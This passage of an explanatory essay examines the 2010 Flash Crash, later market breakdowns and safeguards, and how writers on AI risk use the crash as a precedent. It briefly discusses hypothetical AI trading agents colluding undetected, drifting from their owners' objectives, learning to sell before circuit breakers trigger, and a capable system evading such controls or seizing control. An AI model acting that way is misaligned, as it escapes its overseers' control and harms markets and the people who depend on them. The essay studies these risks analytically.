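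Min and Borch still want firms to adopt the habits, combined with rules for the market as a whole. They suggest, among other things, a stronger duty on market makers to keep trading in a crisis. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them altogether in "a situation of extreme volatility". A stricter duty would keep a firm in the market even when its own systems failed, and Min and Borch accept that it would need exceptions for cases like the severed cables. It would be hard to write exceptions that cover a broken cable but not a frightening fall in prices, since on 6 May traders could not tell a data fault from a real crash.

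### Accidents as failures of control

Vecellio, writing for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, analysed the crash using an engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method treats safety as keeping a process within limits. A controller needs information about the process and commands that can correct it. After an accident, the investigator looks for commands that were missing, unsafe or badly timed, or that stopped too soon. Like Perrow, Leveson accepts that interactions between parts can cause an accident even when no part has failed. They differ on the remedy, since an engineer can add a missing control.

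When Vecellio applied the method to the E-mini, he found a weakness in the pause that had apparently worked so well. Exchange policy fixed its length at five seconds, and nothing in the system checked whether the market had stabilized before trading resumed. The system also did nothing to stop traders from sending far more orders to sell than to buy. He concluded that the market had "inadequate process control". He does not discuss Perrow, but his analysis implies that the crash resulted from faulty design and that better controls might have prevented it.

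An engineer could extend the pause until waiting buy orders reached a set level. But markets are harder to control than boilers because traders know the rules and adjust to them. Some might hold back their bids until others had placed theirs, which would prolong the pause. Vecellio's model also covers only the E-mini, which a single exchange controlled, whereas no one controlled the whole market in shares and exchange-traded funds.

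### Later breakdowns

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled more US share trading than any other securities firm, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had missed one of its eight servers when installing new software. On that server, a signal meant for the new program activated an old, unused one, which began sending millions of unwanted orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old program there too. Knight never recovered, and a competitor soon bought it.

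The attempted repair resembles the operators' response at Three Mile Island, where their training led them to make things worse. The rest looks more like a component failure accident, because investigators could easily trace the loss to one missed installation, which a routine check by a second person would probably have caught. Some traders got better prices than they should have and others got worse ones, but Knight, the country's busiest share dealer, malfunctioned for 45 minutes without causing a general crash. That suggests the market had more slack than Perrow's theory implies, although it helped that Knight covered the losses with its own money.

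In August 2013 Nasdaq halted trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours after a surge of messages overloaded the system that published their prices. A software flaw kept the backup from taking over, and the two failures combined much as Perrow described.

The post-2010 safeguards faced a more direct test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. By then, trading in a share normally stopped for five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. SEC staff counted 1,278 of these halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, an average of nearly three each. Most were in exchange-traded funds, and some funds that held large, well-known companies fell by more than 20 per cent.

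When some of the shares a fund owns have halted or not yet opened, arbitrageurs find it harder to value the fund and riskier to buy it. Some buyers therefore stayed away, which made the fund's own price more likely to drop and trigger a halt. This is probably the best evidence for Perrow's view of safety devices, because pauses that make sense for one share interacted through the links between shares and funds. It is not conclusive, since prices might have fallen further without the pauses, as they did in 2010.

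### The rules since 2010

The first new safeguard was a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. It began with the companies in the S&P 500 and later covered more shares and some exchange-traded funds. Every venue had to stop together, which dealt with the problem in Berman's stadium comparison. From 2013 the exchanges replaced the trial with "limit up–limit down" price bands, which were in use in August 2015. The bands block trades at extreme prices and pause trading only if the price fails to move back. They loosened coupling within each share but added complexity across the market, because they created thousands of separate pauses that can start and end at different times. After 2015 the exchanges changed the reopening procedure so that other venues wait for a share's main exchange before they resume.

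The market-wide circuit breakers also loosened coupling, with less added complexity. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to stop all US share trading for 15 minutes. The earlier version had higher thresholds and did not trigger during the Flash Crash. The new one stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened each time. Both the bands and the breakers started as temporary programmes, but the SEC made the bands permanent in 2019 and the breakers in 2022.

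The SEC removed one source of complexity in late 2010 when it approved a ban on stub quotes. Market makers must now quote within a set distance of the current price.

Other rules target individual firms and exchanges. US brokers must check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and since 2014 a regulation on systems integrity has required exchanges to strengthen and test their technology. The European Union's MiFID II directive, which took effect in 2018, requires trading firms to test their algorithms and maintain "effective systems and risk controls". Min and Borch point out that the directive does not define which controls are suitable, so a firm could comply on paper without making the market much more stable. Rules like these should make another failure like Knight Capital's less likely. They do less to prevent firms from all withdrawing together, and may even make that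 more likely if more firms install similar automatic shutdowns.

Berman said in 2010 that price bands would treat "only the symptom, and not necessarily the cause" of erratic prices. None of the US rules described here specifically bans a program that sells a fixed share of trading volume regardless of price, as the fund group's did on 6 May.

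## The Flash Crash as a precedent in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk use the Flash Crash to argue that automated systems can do serious harm together even when each one works as intended. The crash alone shows that such an event is possible. Some of these writers also rely on Perrow, whose theory commits them to the stronger claim that in certain systems such an event will happen sooner or later.

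### Autonomous weapons and the "flash war"

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used both normal accident theory and the Flash Crash in his work on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person's approval. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumed that such weapons would usually work and asked how much damage one could do when it failed. He argued that the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long people take to correct the failure. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement, so its operator can halt it when it starts to go wrong. An autonomous weapon might, in the extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

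Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty weapon makes a wrong attack every ten seconds and its operators need two minutes to stop it. It would make 12 wrong attacks, and 50 weapons running the same software in the same conditions would make 600. Scharre calls one version of this "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of hacking, enemy trickery, a software error or an unexpected feature of the surroundings. He accepts that better testing would reduce the risk, but a complex weapon can interact with its environment in too many ways for anyone to check them all. Following Perrow, he concludes that complex and tightly coupled systems will always be vulnerable to normal accidents.

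When fifty copies of one program fail in the same way, the result looks more like a component failure accident repeated fifty times than a system accident. Perrow's theory fits better when two enemies' weapons interact, because each side hides its software from the other and nobody can test the combination beforehand. Scharre covers normal accidents between competitors in a separate chapter.

In a *Foreign Policy* article, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he wrote that opposing military systems might produce a "flash war", much as trading programs had produced flash crashes, with the conflict escalating before people could react. If each side's system responds after five seconds with an attack 50% larger than the last, the tenth response comes in under a minute and is nearly 60 times the size of the first attack.

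Whether an exchange of attacks escalates depends heavily on the rule for replying. If each reply is half the size of the last attack, the exchange dies out. Markets also have a natural check that battles lack, since a falling price eventually attracts buyers. Nobody has yet documented a war that started through such an exchange, so Scharre's argument here relies on the market example more than his other arguments do.

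### From weapons to AI in general

In 2018, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended the normal accident argument to AI in general. He argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are often opaque and fast, and because their owners deploy them under competitive pressure. A company or army that slows its systems down for safety may lose to one that does not.

Opacity is not quite what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, though. If a neural network reads one X-ray at a time and a doctor checks each result, the process is still linear and loosely coupled, even if nobody can explain how the network reads the X-rays. Maas's argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that act on one another's outputs without a person in between.

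Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, objected in 2024 that accident theories that focus on how systems are operated neglect how organisations buy and develop software. The Flash Crash partly supports his objection. Someone chose a selling program with no price limit before it sold any contracts, and Knight Capital's later loss began with a faulty installation. Perrow counted design among the possible sources of failure, but Ding's emphasis leads to a more hopeful remedy, since a careful buyer can demand better software. That remedy helps less when the danger comes from the interaction of programs with different owners, because no buyer ordered the combination.

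Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the crash as a case study in what can go wrong among many AI agents (systems that act on their own). They distinguish three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to work together, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents collude when they should compete. They also list seven factors that make failures more likely. The crash best fits "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to one another create feedback loops. They cite both Maas and the study of the crash by Kirilenko and colleagues for their claim that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network.

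One of the main complaints in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025) is that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other. The crash supports this complaint well, since a test of the fund group's selling program in a calm market would probably have found nothing wrong. It offers much less evidence about conflict or collusion, two of the paper's three kinds of failure.

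*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses Perrow to explain how small failures can combine into a disaster, and separately presents the Flash Crash as a precedent for "gradual loss of control". In Chin's scenario, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces human workers, until people can no longer afford what they need and lose their autonomy. Chin concedes that nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash, but argues that it shows how a slow change can end in a sudden catastrophe, since the market moved to high-frequency trading over years and then collapsed within minutes.

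That much is fair, but the rest of the scenario has no counterpart in 2010. Prices recovered within half an hour, people cancelled the worst trades that evening, and regulators rewrote the rules. Investors and exchanges had automated trading but kept the power to overrule the results. Chin's scenario is alarming because people would lose that power too.

### Warnings about AI trading agents

Financial regulators have applied the argument to markets again, usually without mentioning Perrow. The International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) advised regulators to adapt circuit breakers and margin requirements (the deposits traders must put up) for flash crashes that begin with AI.

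Concern grew at the Bank of England over the next two years. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee that watches for threats to the financial system, asked whether trading firms' use of AI could harm financial stability. Global Trading reported his worry that "deep trading agents", which human traders might not fully understand, could collude undetected or make markets more volatile. Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. On 11 November 2026 Hall gave a speech that the Bank of England (2026) lists as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten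 the supply of liquidity.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar case in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank (ECB) forum in Sintra, Portugal. She said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners gave them. She suggested that markets might need a kill switch that stops faulty agents everywhere at once. But she said that trading firms still seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

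Tobias Adrian, who leads the IMF's work on financial sector surveillance, spoke on the same panel. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), he was most concerned that fast automated trading would spread to assets with few traders and no central exchange, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. Neither speech mentions the 2010 crash.

Three weeks later, in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), Adrian wrote that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He also used Perrow's vocabulary, without citing him, when he wrote that AI can make markets "faster and more tightly coupled" under stress.

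Adrian's prediction only partly resembles what happened on 6 May 2010. As in the prediction, coding errors did not cause the crash, but the programs in the futures market were doing different things rather than reacting in parallel. The prediction more closely matches the later phase in individual shares, when many firms' automatic pauses took them out of the market at about the same time.

### Simulated AI investors

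In May 2026 the ECB published a model that tests how AI investors behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The investors must decide whether to redeem their mutual fund shares for cash. The full paper, *Ex Machina*, builds on a standard 2010 model by Chen and colleagues. When many investors redeem, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear the cost. If the fund's assets are weak enough, it fails whatever investors do. If they are strong enough, it survives even when everyone redeems, so nobody has a good reason to. Between those levels, redeeming makes sense only for an investor who expects others to redeem.

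The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, updates its estimate of the reward from each, and comes to prefer the best. The other used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. When the fund was strong, all the Q-learning investors redeemed anyway and none of the language-model investors did. At intermediate levels of fund strength, the language models coordinated poorly, which made their redemptions harder to predict.

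The ECB attributes the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect": someone who has been burned once avoids the stove and never learns that it is usually cold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. Staying is better, with an average of 1.8. A program's estimate of the value of staying starts at 2 and moves 60 per cent of the way towards each new result. The first bad result cuts the estimate to 0.8, below the value of redeeming, so a program that always chooses the option with the higher estimate never stays again. After 20 rounds, about 88 per cent of such programs will have had a bad result and switched permanently to redeeming.

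This is useful evidence that investors can all make the same mistake without receiving the same signal. The two kinds of AI agents also behaved so differently that a warning about "AI agents" in general is too broad. But the model describes a run on one fund rather than trading in a live market, so it cannot show how likely another Flash Crash is.

Another experiment tested for herding, in which traders follow the crowd instead of their own information. Lee (2026) describes the test, which used 32 AI agents in four sessions of eight and copied an earlier laboratory study of human traders as closely as possible. The AI agents relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had. But they herded when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit in conditions where following others was profitable.

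The result is less reassuring than it looks because each agent's decision was the average of answers from the same four language models. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when agents differ. An agent that ignores the crowd may also still sell at the same moment as thousands of others if they all read the same news and reason the same way, which is the danger Adrian describes.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate how risk grows as more traders use AI. They derive a multiplier of 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* measures how strongly AI trading feeds back on itself and rises with adoption. The multiplier is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. The earlier simple model of the fund group's selling program has the same form, with *r* equal to 0.09*k*. A market like this can seem stable for a long time and then become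 much more fragile after a small further rise in adoption. Regulators cannot work out *r* for a real market from the formula alone, and it may be hard to measure before something goes wrong.

*Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare them with rule-based programs and find out what makes the agents' behaviour correlated.

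### Where the comparison holds

AI agents could also act too quickly for people to respond, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. An agent built on a large language model may take seconds to reason about a decision, far longer than the trading programs of 2010 took, but the crash lasted minutes and people still could not work out what was happening in time. A group of such agents could easily outpace a committee, or a commander who must first be woken.

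Similarity among programs probably matters more now than it did in 2010. Competing firms mostly wrote their own trading programs then, and these still shared behaviours such as stopping when losses grew. Many of today's AI agents run on models from a few companies, and Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. Adrian adds that regulators could increase this concentration by favouring a short list of approved suppliers. If thousands of copies make the same mistake, though, the cause may be quite easy to find, and Perrow's theory would add little to the explanation.

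Competition is also a problem outside finance, where it is harder to manage. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems that wait for a person. An exchange can impose the same pause on every trader, so no firm falls behind by stopping, but no equivalent authority can impose a pause on rival armies.

AI-based strategies may be more opaque than the trading programs of 2010. A firm then could read its program's rules, even if it could not foresee how they would interact with other firms' rules. Adrian warns that even expert firms may be unable to explain why their own AI systems traded as they did in a crisis. After a future crash, investigators might reconstruct every order to the millisecond, as they did for 2010, and still not know why the AI systems sent them.

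### Where it breaks down

The mild outcome in 2010 depended on exchanges being able to pause trading and undo part of the damage afterwards. Scharre noted that battlefields lack such fail-safes. Two enemies could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust the other to observe it, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Open computer networks largely lack these fail-safes too, because no single operator can halt everyone and a data theft can't be reversed. The crash is therefore reasonable evidence that fast systems can trigger one another, but it is a poor guide to how bad the result would be elsewhere and, if anything, makes recovery look too easy.

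Trading programs in 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, and Scharre assumed in 2016 that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do and cannot use common sense when conditions change. He allowed in a footnote that a future general AI might adapt to new situations, but thought it could cause more serious problems. Current AI agents can plan and adapt to some extent. An agent given the fund group's order might have detected that buyers were disappearing and stopped selling, or it might have learned to sell faster before a circuit breaker could trigger.

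Goldstein (2026) describes a model, developed with Dou and Ji, in which AI speculators that can plan learn to buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, causing something like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) identifies the victims as positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have been rising. The price chart might resemble that of the Flash Crash, but the cause would be quite different. The speculators in the model profit from the fall, whereas in 2010 the large seller lost money and the high-frequency firms were following their usual pattern.

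The crash is even less informative about a single AI system that pursues the wrong goal. On 6 May most programs did what their owners wanted, and the harm came from their combined effect. Many of the gravest warnings about AI concern one powerful system whose aims conflict with people's. Chin treats that danger separately, as "sudden loss of control", and uses as a precedent the 1973 military coup in Chile, in which people took power deliberately.

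The two dangers need different remedies. Exchanges could reduce the risk of another Flash Crash by changing how programs interact, without altering any program's goal. A circuit breaker offers little protection against a capable system that tries to evade it. Better training might make such a system safe, but Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that serve their owners faithfully can still harm one another when those owners' interests conflict.

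Breeden worries about agents that respond alike and whose objectives have also drifted. To explain a crash caused by such agents, investigators would have to examine what each agent was trying to do as well as how its orders affected the others. The order records that explained so much about the 2010 crash would show only those effects.
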